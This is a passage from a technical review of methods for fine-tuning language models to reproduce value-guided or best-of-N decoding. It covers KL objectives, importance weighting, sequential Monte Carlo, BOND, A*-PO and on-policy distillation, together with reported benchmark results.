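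The same formula shows that the training signal can be weak. A student that starts as the base model can reduce its loss by at most $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_g\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time and an exact guide makes it succeed every time, that KL is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. Over a 300-token solution, this averages about 0.01 per token, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary randomness in word choice without many samples.

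### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The likelihood loss minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_g\|\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the guided model's responses, while the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_g)$, averages over the student's. Both are zero when the two models agree, so the choice between them matters only because, in practice, no student can match its target perfectly.

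Suppose the guided model solves a problem by method A 49.5% of the time, by method B 49.5% of the time, and gets it wrong 1% of the time. Compare two imperfect students:

| Student | Method A | Method B | Wrong | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the first student, which keeps both methods but is wrong 30% of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the second, which is almost always right but has nearly lost method B. Researchers call the first tendency mode-covering and the second mode-seeking. Losing a method may not matter to a user who wants one answer, but it is a drawback if the developer plans to take a majority vote or search for better responses in a later round.

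The student's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, a reverse KL. Fine-tuning on guided text minimises a different divergence, even when the guide is exact. Minimising the reverse KL directly requires sampling responses from the student during training and evaluating the target's probability for each. With $\pi^*$ as the target, this is equivalent to the original reinforcement-learning problem. The likelihood loss avoids reinforcement learning, but it may leave the student with too much probability on poor responses.

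### What the guide adds to the data

If step 2 keeps only correct answers, the developer could instead sample from the base model without a guide and keep its correct answers, a procedure called rejection sampling. With an exact guide and a 0-or-1 reward, both procedures give the same distribution of training responses for each prompt, because tilting preserves the relative probabilities of responses with equal rewards.

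Guidance reduces the number of attempts needed to find a correct response. A base model that succeeds 5% of the time needs 20 attempts on average, and an exact guide at $\eta = 0.3$ would bring this below two. With a fixed number of attempts, guidance would also produce correct responses to more of the hard problems. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, sixteen attempts have a 15% probability of including a success, which increases to 81% if guidance raises the success rate to 10%.

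Learned guides can save much less. On MATH, Q# gave Llama 3 8B only about two more correct responses per hundred attempts, and each attempt takes more compute because the guide has to run. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) has a more encouraging result for steering during generation. Its method reweights and resamples partial responses using rewards, without training a guide. On 82 coding tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy kept rising with the token budget after best-of-N had levelled off. The paper suggests generating training data as one use for the method.

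### Correcting the guide's errors

Filtering by the true reward is the simplest protection against a bad guide. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which trains models on images and text, removes expert responses with wrong final answers because training on them would contradict the outcome reward. Filtering can also make the training data better than the guided model's raw output. If the model is right 60% of the time, the filtered training set is still all correct, except for any wrong answers the checker misses.

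But a filter can't restore the right proportions among the responses that pass. Suppose the base model writes algebraic and geometric proofs equally often, and a flawed guide makes 90% of them algebraic. If all the proofs are correct, they all pass, and the student learns the 9-to-1 preference. Importance weights correct this by multiplying each response's loss by

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{\pi_g(y\mid x)}.$$

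A geometric proof then counts nine times as much as an algebraic one. The minimiser of the weighted loss is $\pi^*$ even when the guide is wrong, as long as the guided model can produce every response that $\pi^*$ can. MAVIS doesn't meet this condition because it drops every token outside its top 15.

With an exact guide, all responses to a prompt have the same weight, so the spread of the weights is a useful check on the guide. A wide spread also makes the weights impractical to use. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $n$ weighted responses are equivalent to about $n e^{-\sigma^2}$ equally weighted ones. That is 37% of the sample at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.01% at $\sigma = 3$. Small errors at hundreds of tokens can easily add up to a standard deviation of 3.

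Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the correction during generation instead. The server keeps a set of partial responses, called particles, and extends each one by a token with the guide's help. It then computes a weight for each particle and resamples, duplicating those with high weights and dropping many of the others. At the last step, the true reward replaces the guide's estimate.

### Fine-tuning on token-level guidance

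Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, fine-tune a model on text from this kind of sampler. Their base model has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories. They chose toxic stories as the target because the base model almost never writes them. The reward is the log of a classifier's toxicity probability, and the guidance strength corresponds to $\eta = 0.1$.

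The base model's stories have a mean toxicity of 0.010, against 0.913 for the target distribution. Rejection sampling draws exact samples from the target but accepts only 0.06% of stories. The gap also makes the guide hard to train, since hardly any of its training examples contain useful rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore fine-tune the base model on SMC samples with the likelihood loss, retrain the guide on the new model, and repeat.

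Tilting the new model by the full reward would apply the reward twice. To keep the original target, Kim and colleagues replace the factor $e^{r/\eta}$ in round $m$ with

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}}{\pi_m(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_m$ is the student after $m$ rounds. Multiplying $\pi_m$ by this factor gives the original tilted distribution again, however far the student has moved.

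Over successive rounds, the samples came closer to the target in toxicity and diversity. Kim and colleagues report better results than with DPO or with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The forward KL from the target to the guided model, measured without resampling, fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after the first round and barely changed after the second (7.02).

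Those KL values are surprisingly high. Given the acceptance rate and the target's mean toxicity, the unguided base model has a forward KL of at most about 6.6, assuming all the figures use natural logarithms. By this measure, the guided model was further from the target than the unguided base model. The resampling step, with 100 particles in training and 50 in testing, must therefore have done much to bring the samples closer to the target. The experiment shows that the loop can run with token-level guidance, but it used a tiny model and a single story opening, so it provides little evidence of how well the loop would work for a large assistant.

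### Tree search as the expert

*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that uses a value function both to guide decoding and to produce training data. The idea comes from AlphaZero, a game-playing program that alternates search with training. The value function predicts ordinary values, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses them to choose each step. The search repeatedly follows promising branches from the current prefix, scores the prefix it reaches, and passes that score back to the earlier steps. It then picks the next step according to how often it visited each option.

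On GSM8K, Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 7B and searched over sentences, with up to six candidates at each step. On an alignment task scored by a reward model, they used the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 small and searched over single tokens, to a depth of at most 64. They ran one round of training: they searched on the training prompts, fine-tuned the model on the successful responses, and retrained the guide on all the responses. In the table, "guide" covers both the value function and a model that predicts the final reward.

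| System | GSM8K accuracy | Alignment reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no search | 41.4% | 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned on rejection samples, no search | 47.5% | 1.16 |
| Fine-tuned on search results, no search | 47.9% | 1.87 |
| Original model and guide, with search | 51.9% | 2.22 |
| Original model, retrained guide, with search | 53.2% | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuned model, original guide, with search | 54.1% | 2.53 |
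| Fine-tuned model, retrained guide, with search | 56.5% | 2.67 |
| PPO, no search | not tested | 2.53 |

Fine-tuning on guided responses achieved about three-fifths of the gain from search on GSM8K and four-fifths on the alignment task. On GSM8K, it beat the rejection-sampling baseline, which needed no search, by only 0.4 points, well within the sampling error.

The amount of computation needed to find good responses probably explains this. On GSM8K, search used 561 tokens per problem to reach 51.9%, while a reward-weighted vote over ordinary samples reached 52.3% with about 500. On the alignment task, search reached a reward of 2.22 with 186 forward passes, while the best of several ordinary samples reached 1.52 with 580. Guided data clearly beat rejection samples only on the alignment task, where search also found good responses with less computation. Even there, PPO did better than the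 fine-tuned student, although Feng and colleagues note that PPO had many updates and the student had only one.

After a later round of distillation, the student can outperform the previous round's guided system. In robotics, *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) reports that two rounds of distillation raised a policy's success rate from 13.3% to 20.0% and then to 46.7%. The first-round policy had reached 40.0% when guided by its value function.

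The expert can be entirely separate from the language model. Molfetta and colleagues trained separate networks to play board games, turned their search records into written explanations, and discarded any record that they couldn't reproduce by replaying the game. Training on this text raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6, although the gains varied between models. Because the expert supplies strategies from outside the base model, the result doesn't measure how well a student learns from guidance of its own output.

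### Distilling best-of-N

Best-of-N doesn't need a guide for partial responses, because a reward model compares finished ones. Training a student to imitate it is still the same problem, and it is the best-studied case because the target has an exact formula. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the general version. When ties and repeated responses are rare, it simplifies to

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y\mid x) \approx N\,F(y)^{N-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

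where $F(y)$ is the fraction of base-model responses that score no higher than $y$. With $N = 8$, the probability of a top response rises eightfold, while that of a median response falls to one-sixteenth. This is also a form of tilting, with $\ln F(y)$ as the score and $\eta = 1/(N-1)$. The size of the reward has no effect, only its rank.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows why the best-of-N distribution is a good target for fine-tuning. A best-of-N response beats a base-model response with probability $N/(N+1)$, at a KL divergence from the base model of $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. For $N = 8$, the win rate is 88.9% and the KL is 1.20. No other distribution with the same KL can improve the win rate by as much as one percentage point. A developer who cares about the size of the reward rather than the win rate may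 want a different target.

BOND trains the student on a weighted sum of both divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence:

$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{BoN}}\|\pi_\theta) + a\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{BoN}}).$$

The forward part is ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-N samples. The reverse part leads to a policy gradient, a reinforcement-learning update that makes the student's own high-scoring responses more likely. Its reward is $\ln F(y)$, which Sessa and colleagues estimate by comparing each response with a few samples from the base model. In a summarisation experiment with $N = 8$, an equal mix of the two parts reduced both divergences and raised the reward rank about as much as reverse KL alone. Forward KL alone raised it less.

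Gui and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the winning responses alone barely improved on the base model, even though the loss has the right minimiser. The KL of 1.20 helps to explain this, since it is the most that training could take off the loss for an entire response. Their method, BoNBoN, adds a loss on pairs made of the best response $y^+$ and the worst response $y^-$:

$$\left(\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} - c_N\right)^2,\qquad c_N = (N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac1k.$$

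The constant $c_N$ is the average amount by which best-of-N widens the log-probability gap between the two responses. For $N = 8$ it is about 18, a far larger signal than 1.20. With the paired loss alone, the student can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the worse one falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Keeping the likelihood loss as a second term prevents this by keeping the winner's probability from falling.

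In tests on dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, BoNBoN came close to best-of-N's win rate with little change in response length. DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average length to reach similar win rates. The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment shows that BoNBoN can imitate best-of-N, but not that people would prefer its responses.

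### Making best-of-N distillation cheaper

Training with large values of $N$ takes a lot of compute because every example requires $N$ responses. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating a small selection step. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 model gives best-of-4, and ten such steps would give best-of-1,024. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws one response from the student and two from an anchor, a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. It fine-tunes on the better anchor response and penalises the student's response by $\ln 16$ if it scores below both. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\ln 2$, the same as the score $\ln F$ would give.

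On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward at a given KL than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at any of four regularisation strengths. Google DeepMind also used J-BOND to fine-tune the released Gemma 1.1 models, so this form of distillation has worked outside small experiments.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reduces the amount of sampling further. It proves that repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of a game between two models, where each model's objective is to write responses that score at least as well as the other's. WIND solves a closely related game based on the plain win rate. Each update depends on how often a response beats the current model's other responses. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), an earlier method, estimates this by sampling several responses and comparing them all. WIND samples only two responses per prompt and uses the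 result of their comparison as a noisy label. Training with squared error averages out this noise across examples, as it does for a guide trained on single rollouts.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds with each method, using their own variant of J-BOND:

| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag (common sense) | MMLU (general knowledge) | MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
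| SPPO | 74.9% | 80.9% | 65.6% | 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1% | 77.4% | 65.8% | 7.78 |
| WIND | 77.2% | 79.3% | 65.9% | 8.20 |

WIND's lead over J-BOND on GSM8K is about the size of the sampling error, the three methods are nearly equal on MMLU, and SPPO is ahead on HellaSwag. The better argument for WIND is the shorter running time that Yang and colleagues report, with the savings coming from the generation of training responses.

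## Fine-tuning on soft-value targets

Text from a guided model shows which tokens were chosen, but not how the guide rated them against the alternatives. Fine-tuning can use these ratings directly. At the optimum, soft values determine how much more or less likely each token should be than under the base model, and a student can be trained towards those ratios.

### The log-ratio identity

Rearranging the additive form of the guided rule gives the log-ratio identity:

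$$\eta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = Q^*(x, y_{<t}, y_t) - V^*(x, y_{<t}).$$

The right-hand side is the token's soft advantage, the change in the best achievable score when the token is added to the text. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of finishing correctly before a certain token and a 1% chance after it. At $\eta = 0.1$, the soft value falls from 0.93 to 0.54, so the log-ratio is about −3.9. The student should make that token about 50 times less likely than the base model does.

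Because a token's soft value is also that of the prefix it creates, adding up the identity over a whole response cancels every intermediate value. Only the reward at the end and the soft value of the prompt remain:

$$\eta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - V^*(x).$$

For a prompt that the base model answers correctly 5% of the time, $V^*$ is 0.70 at $\eta = 0.1$. Fine-tuning should then make each correct response about 20 times more likely and each wrong one about 1,100 times less likely.

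### A regression loss for whole responses

Putting the student in place of $\pi^*$ and squaring the error turns the identity into a loss:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\left(\eta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - V^*(x)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the training responses come from. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves that the loss has the same minimiser for any $\mu$ that covers all possible responses, provided the student can represent $\pi^*$. The likelihood loss on guided text lacks this property without importance weights. The regression also learns from wrong responses, which filtering discards.

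A student that can't match $\pi^*$ exactly will learn a different approximation under this loss than under the KL-penalised objective. As Zhang shows, the regression minimises the average squared log-ratio between the student and $\pi^*$ over the training responses. If $\pi^*$ makes a wrong response 1,100 times less likely and the student makes it a million times less likely, the regression penalises the student heavily, although neither model would write the response in practice.

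The loss also requires $V^*(x)$ for every training prompt, and an error in this value shifts all the targets for that prompt by the same amount. One response is not enough to estimate $V^*(x)$, because the log-average of a single exponentiated reward is just that reward. Using the same response for the estimate and the loss would therefore make every target zero.

### A*-PO: one value per prompt

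A*-PO, which Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, solves this by sampling from the base model in advance. It has two stages:

1. Draw eight base-model responses to each training prompt, and compute $\hat V^*(x)$ as the log-average of their exponentiated rewards.
2. Train the student's weights on the regression loss, with one fresh response per prompt from the current student.

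The estimates stay fixed throughout the second stage, so A*-PO needs neither a value network nor several responses per prompt during training.

In their experiments, Brantley and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.5 when estimating $V^*$, to get a smoother estimate, and to 0.001 in the loss, to let the student move further from the base model. But the identity holds only when the two values are equal. With a 5% success rate, $\hat V^*$ is 0.14 and the loss's target log-ratio for correct responses is about 860, although a log-ratio of 3 would be enough to make every response correct.

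The student can't get close to such targets, and the log-ratio term, multiplied by 0.001, stays small. The update is therefore close to that of REINFORCE, raising or lowering the probability of each response in proportion to $r - \hat V^*$. Here $\hat V^*$ is a baseline, subtracted from the reward to reduce noise. The results below are thus better evidence for using a precomputed baseline that takes little compute than for regression onto exact soft values.

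Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 7,500 MATH questions. They compared A*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL, a method that regresses on the difference in reward between two responses. The last three columns are for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | MATH500, 1.5B | MATH500, 3B | MATH500, 7B | Training hours | Peak GPU memory | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.8% | 50.8% | 62.8% | – | – | – |
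| PPO | 57.0% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 57.8% | 67.0% | 74.6% | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 57.8% | 66.2% | 76.2% | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 |

Given the sampling error of about 2 points, the four methods are roughly equal on accuracy. A*-PO took less time to train, even counting its first stage, and had lower KL. The pattern was similar for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 16,384-token context. A*-PO trained in 49 hours, PPO in 88 and GRPO in 90, and their average accuracies on four sets of competition problems were 21.6%, 21.5% and 21.0%.

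Accuracy improved as the number of base-model samples per prompt rose from one, and levelled off at around eight. It also improved as the $\eta$ used for $\hat V^*$ fell towards 1/8. A smaller $\eta$ may make $\hat V^*$ a better baseline by raising it above the base model's success rate, closer to the reward the student gets later in training. Dropping the prompts on which all eight samples failed cut training time by 28% without reducing accuracy.

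Q# uses the same log-average over base-model completions but leaves the base model untouched. It needs values for unsampled prefixes, so it trains a network to predict them and keeps running that network during decoding. A*-PO needs values only for its training prompts and can discard them after training. Brantley and colleagues also point out that A*-PO uses the true reward of each complete response, so its error bound doesn't grow with vocabulary size, unlike the bound for Q#. Both bounds require the base model to have some chance of success.

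A*-PO improved the 7B model's accuracy on MATH problems by 13.4 points, and Q# improved Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.8. These gains aren't directly comparable because the base models differ, and some of A*-PO's gain may come from teaching a purely pretrained model to present its answers properly. The KL figures don't help compare the methods either, because A*-PO's are so much smaller that they are probably on a different scale, such as an average per token.

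### Path consistency inside a response

The whole-response loss gives one equation for several hundred tokens, so a single bad step lowers the probability of every token in the solution.

Adding up the identity over part of a response gives more precise targets. For the tokens from position $s$ to position $t$,

$$\eta \sum_{i=s}^{t} \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = V^*(x, y_{\le t}) - V^*(x, y_{<s}),$$

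with the reward in place of $V^*$ if the stretch reaches the end. Researchers call this property path consistency. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) adapted it from game control to text generation, with one loss for single tokens and another for the stretch from a given token to the end of the text.

Path consistency is informative only if the values come from somewhere other than the student. *Soft Policy Optimization* defines the student's implied value of a prefix as the estimated soft value of the prompt plus $\eta$ times the sum of the student's log-ratios so far. These implied values satisfy path consistency on every stretch, whatever the student's weights. They can differ only from the reward at the end, and penalizing that difference gives the whole-response loss again. Separate values can come from a guide or from extra base-model completions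 that start partway through the response.

*Soft Policy Optimization* tests the second option on competitive programming with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A search through correct solutions located the tokens where the base model's chance of success changed sharply, using ten completions at each point it visited to estimate that chance. Training the student's implied values towards these estimates improved performance significantly. Adding the same completions as ordinary training examples, labelled only with their final rewards, made no difference, so the gain came from the mid-response values rather than the extra data. Without these targets, the method solved more problems than PPO within ten attempts but fewer on a single attempt (6.0% to 6.3%, against 8.4% for PPO).

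Training on ordinary values would teach the student a different policy. Zhang derives a token-level regression on ordinary advantages, which measure how much a token changes the expected reward when the current model finishes unguided. This version needs no guide, because the final reward is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the value. But its target is the one-step rule that went left in the two-branch tree. Regression on soft values leads to $\pi^*$, though the final reward can't replace a soft value as simply. Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

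### Reading values from another model

Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), from Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, gets its values from a larger model that someone has already trained with DPO. It treats the teacher's raw token scores as soft values, following the interpretation in *From r to Q*, and takes their log-sum as the value of the prefix:

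$$V_T(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a e^{Q_T(s,a)/\beta}.$$

TVKD adds the change in $V_T$ from one prefix to the next as an extra reward in the student's DPO loss, on a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. The teacher is related to a value-guided model in that TVKD uses a soft value function, but no guide reweights a base model, and the student never trains towards a tilted distribution.

Kwon and colleagues argue from a classic result on reward shaping that rewards of this form can't change the optimal policy. The argument has a gap for responses of finite length. The changes in $V_T$ add up to the last value minus the first, and the first is the same for both responses in a pair. If the last value were zero for every complete response, as the classic result requires, the extra reward would cancel out of the loss. TVKD therefore works by giving different responses different last values,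 which can change the optimal policy.

Those scores may still be useful. Kwon and colleagues report consistent improvements on conversation and general benchmarks for student models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, with teachers of 7 and 8 billion.

### Distilling the guided model on the student's own text

On-policy distillation makes full use of a guide, because the student sees a target for the whole next-token distribution. The student writes a response. At each prefix in it, the base model and the guide compute the guided next-token distribution $\pi_g$, and the student minimises its divergence from that distribution:

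$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_g(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The sum of these per-token divergences over the student's own text equals the reverse KL between complete responses. When the guide is exact, this is the right measure of the student's shortfall. In practice, training usually holds the prefixes fixed during each update and ignores how early tokens affect later prefixes. A student flexible enough to match the teacher at every prefix reaches the same minimum whether or not training accounts for this effect.

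With a guided teacher, minimising each term in the loss means maximising the guide's predicted value at that term's prefix, minus the penalty for drift. This follows from the algebra that gave $\pi^*$.

Most recent work on language models uses this loss with other kinds of teacher. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) uses a target close to a guided one, but has no value function. The teacher is the same network as the student, with written feedback such as a compiler's error messages added to its prompt. Li and colleagues train the teacher towards a reward-tilted distribution, then distil it into the student with a per-token KL on the student's text. The method did better than GRPO-style training and earlier self-distillation on science questions and code, but plain reinforcement learning from final rewards still worked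 best on difficult mathematics.

### Candidates without a score

A guide that scores only the 20 most likely tokens leaves the rest of the target distribution undefined. Setting the other tokens' target probability to zero makes the reverse KL infinite if the student gives them any probability. Forward KL stays finite, but it trains the student to give those tokens zero probability too.

Evolutionary Guided Decoding gives each unscored token the value of the current prefix, which works better here. By the log-ratio identity, the token's target log-ratio is then zero, so the student should assign it the same probability as the base model, a sensible default when the guide has no information.

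Another option is to merge all unscored tokens into one category and compare only its total probability. Zhang derives the exact error for a KL between two next-token distributions, and in the notation here it is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{merged}} = m\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{tail})\,\|\,\pi_g(\cdot \mid \text{tail})\big),$$

where $m$ is the student's total probability on the unscored tokens. If $m$ is 1% and the divergence among those tokens is 2, the merged loss is too low by only 0.02 at that prefix. Over 300 tokens, though, the error comes to 6, nearly as much as the KL of a whole Q# response on MATH. The student could therefore drift among rare tokens without the loss registering it.

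Regression on single tokens avoids scoring many candidates at each position, because it needs values only for the tokens the student wrote. A guide that scores every prefix of a response can provide all of these values in one pass, whereas scoring 20 candidates at each of 300 positions takes 6,000 scores. However, with single-token regression the student learns nothing about the tokens it didn't write.

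### When the teacher's advice is wrong

On-policy distillation trains the student on the teacher's predictions for prefixes that the teacher might never have written, where those predictions may be less reliable. This problem is worse for a guide, because it is trained on text from the base model or the guided model, and the target multiplies its errors by $1/\eta$.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, measured the problem using ordinary teachers, mostly models trained by GRPO. They compared the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to each student response. In a substantial fraction of cases throughout training, the teacher gave a correct response a lower probability than the student did, or a wrong response a higher one. Their method, reward-aligned on-policy distillation, leaves those responses out of the update.

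This filter raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.7% to 45.9% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. It needs no extra responses or teacher evaluations. The same check would work for a guided teacher, since the guided model also assigns a probability to every response. The filter checks only whole responses, so a wrong teacher signal on one token can still pass if the response's total has the right sign.

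*When to Follow the Teacher* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) introduces advantage-based on-policy distillation, which weights each token the teacher recommends by the change in expected reward if the student takes that token and then finishes the response itself. Training pushes the student away from tokens with a negative weight. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate these weights without generating new continuations, by reweighting the tokens the student wrote according to the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, capped at 4. The teacher is either a larger model or the student with the correct solution in its prompt, so it isn't value-guided. The method does use the current student's ordinary values, to set how strongly the student is trained to follow the teacher.

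With a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a larger teacher, the method beat the baselines by 2.4 points on AIME 2024 and 3.3 points on AMC, two sets of competition math problems. Results on code were mixed, as plain on-policy distillation did better on one benchmark and GRPO did better on another measure.

The motivation for these weights also applies to guided teachers. A teacher may recommend a step from which it could solve the problem but the student could not. Soft values carry the same risk because they assume the best possible choices later. In the two-branch tree, going right has a soft value of 0.70 at $\eta = 0.1$, but a student that behaves like the base model at the second choice earns 0.05 by going right and 0.1 by going left. Plain distillation would therefore lower the student's reward until it had learned the second choice as well.

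Advantage weights would prevent that early loss, but they would also work against the guide's correct advice. The weight on going right stays negative until the student's success rate there passes 10%. If the student stops going right before then, it may never reach the second choice often enough to learn it. Weights based on the current student therefore limit the damage from a bad guide but make it harder to learn from a good one.

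### Value-tilted targets in robotics

REPAIR, a method for training robots, comes closest to distillation from a true value-guided teacher. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start with a general model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. This model handles most of a task but often fails at precise steps, such as inserting a peg. For each such step, they use reinforcement learning to train a small specialist controller and a critic that predicts the value of an action. They then transfer the specialists' skills into the general model, so the robot can run without the specialists.

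The training target is a tilted distribution,

$$p(a \mid s) \propto \pi_E(a \mid s)\, e^{A_E(s,a)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the specialist, $A_E$ is the critic's relative score and $\tau$ has the role of $\eta$. In practice, the specialist proposes eight actions, and the student trains on all eight with weights from the critic. The teacher is therefore truly value-guided, with two differences from the language-model case. It tilts a specialist rather than the student's own base model, and it rescales the critic's scores to a standard deviation of 1 at each observation.

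The rescaling makes the tilt very strong. With $\tau = 0.1$, an action one standard deviation above average gets 22,000 times the weight of an average one, even if the critic assigns them nearly equal values. The target is therefore close to picking the best of eight proposals.

Jiang and colleagues compared several targets on a two-armed peg task, using the same recorded observations and 30 trials for each target. Copying the specialist's recorded actions gave 60% success. Copying one newly sampled specialist action gave 67%, using eight samples with equal weights gave 77%, and weighting those samples with the critic gave 90%. The last step isolates the effect of the values, but it added four successes in 30 trials, so the size of that effect is quite uncertain.

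Including the student's own runs in the training data also helped. After training on 20 specialist-assisted runs, the student succeeded in 90% of trials on the peg task and 80% on a table-clearing task. When ten of those runs were replaced with the student's own, it succeeded in every trial on both tasks. Across all six tasks, the final student matched the specialists' 100% success rate and moved more smoothly.

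The critic had to keep learning during this second stage. When Jiang and colleagues froze it, the student's performance held steady at first and then gradually declined, as it also did with equal weights. When they kept updating the critic, the success rate rose to 100% and stayed there. For a language model, the switching procedure from Q# could provide similar updates if the student, rather than the guided model, wrote the prefixes.

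## Whether fine-tuned weights reproduce the guided model

A single network could in principle assign the same next-token probabilities as the guided model. A student may still fail to match them because it was trained on too few good samples, it has too little capacity, or the optimiser could not remove behaviour the model already had.

A shortage of good samples mostly affects hard prompts. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with their own method, which scores answers by their probability instead of checking them. GRPO scored 3.8 points lower on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, with the same starting model and budget. They traced the gap to prompts on which every sampled answer got the same reward, so GRPO had no difference in reward to learn from.

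The fine-tuned model's capacity matters because the guided model it has to reproduce does more computation per token than the base model. In Q#, the guide runs after the base model has produced a shortlist of tokens, and it takes each candidate as input. The fine-tuned model has to make the same choice in one pass, before any candidate is available as input.

The optimiser can fail even when the teacher is good, the data contains the right behaviour and the network could represent it. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a teacher good at a given position if it gives more probability than the student does to tokens that lead to success. It adds that the training algorithm still has to turn the teacher's knowledge into a useful gradient, and that different distillation losses produce very different gradients from the same teacher.

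### Judging an answer and producing one

People often argue for a separate guide because judging a response is easier than generating one. Zhou and colleagues use this idea to explain why a small network might steer a much larger one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) connects it to computational complexity. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding a language model's most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model.

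Guiding is harder than this comparison suggests, because the guide has to judge unfinished answers. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, but deciding whether a half-filled grid has a solution can be as hard as solving it. The advantage of judging is therefore largest when mistakes show up quickly, as with an arithmetic slip, and smallest when the consequences of an early choice appear much later.

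A guide still has one advantage at early choices because it can test each candidate separately. With five possible next steps, it makes five yes-or-no predictions, while a student has to compute all five internally and output the best step. This favours a separate guide when each prediction is easy but the student has trouble learning to make them all before choosing.

### The star-graph experiment

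Zhou and colleagues tested a task of this kind, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed in 2024. The task uses a star graph $G(d,\ell)$, which has $d$ paths of length $\ell$ leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges, the start node and a goal node, and the model has to write the path from start to goal.

Only the first step requires planning. After that, each node has one way forward, so the model can look up the next edge in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues pre-trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 random graphs with their correct paths, and the models learned the shortcut of picking the first node at random and following that path to its end. On new graphs, this finds the correct path with probability $1/d$, which is 50% for $G(2,5)$, 33% for $G(3,8)$ and 20% for $G(5,5)$. Accuracy on the training graphs was nearly perfect, so the models had memorised those graphs' first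 steps without learning how to find them.

The next stage used another 200,000 graphs. DPO and RPO used training pairs, each with the correct path and a wrong path from the pre-trained model. RPO is a variant of DPO with an extra likelihood term that keeps the probability of the preferred response high.

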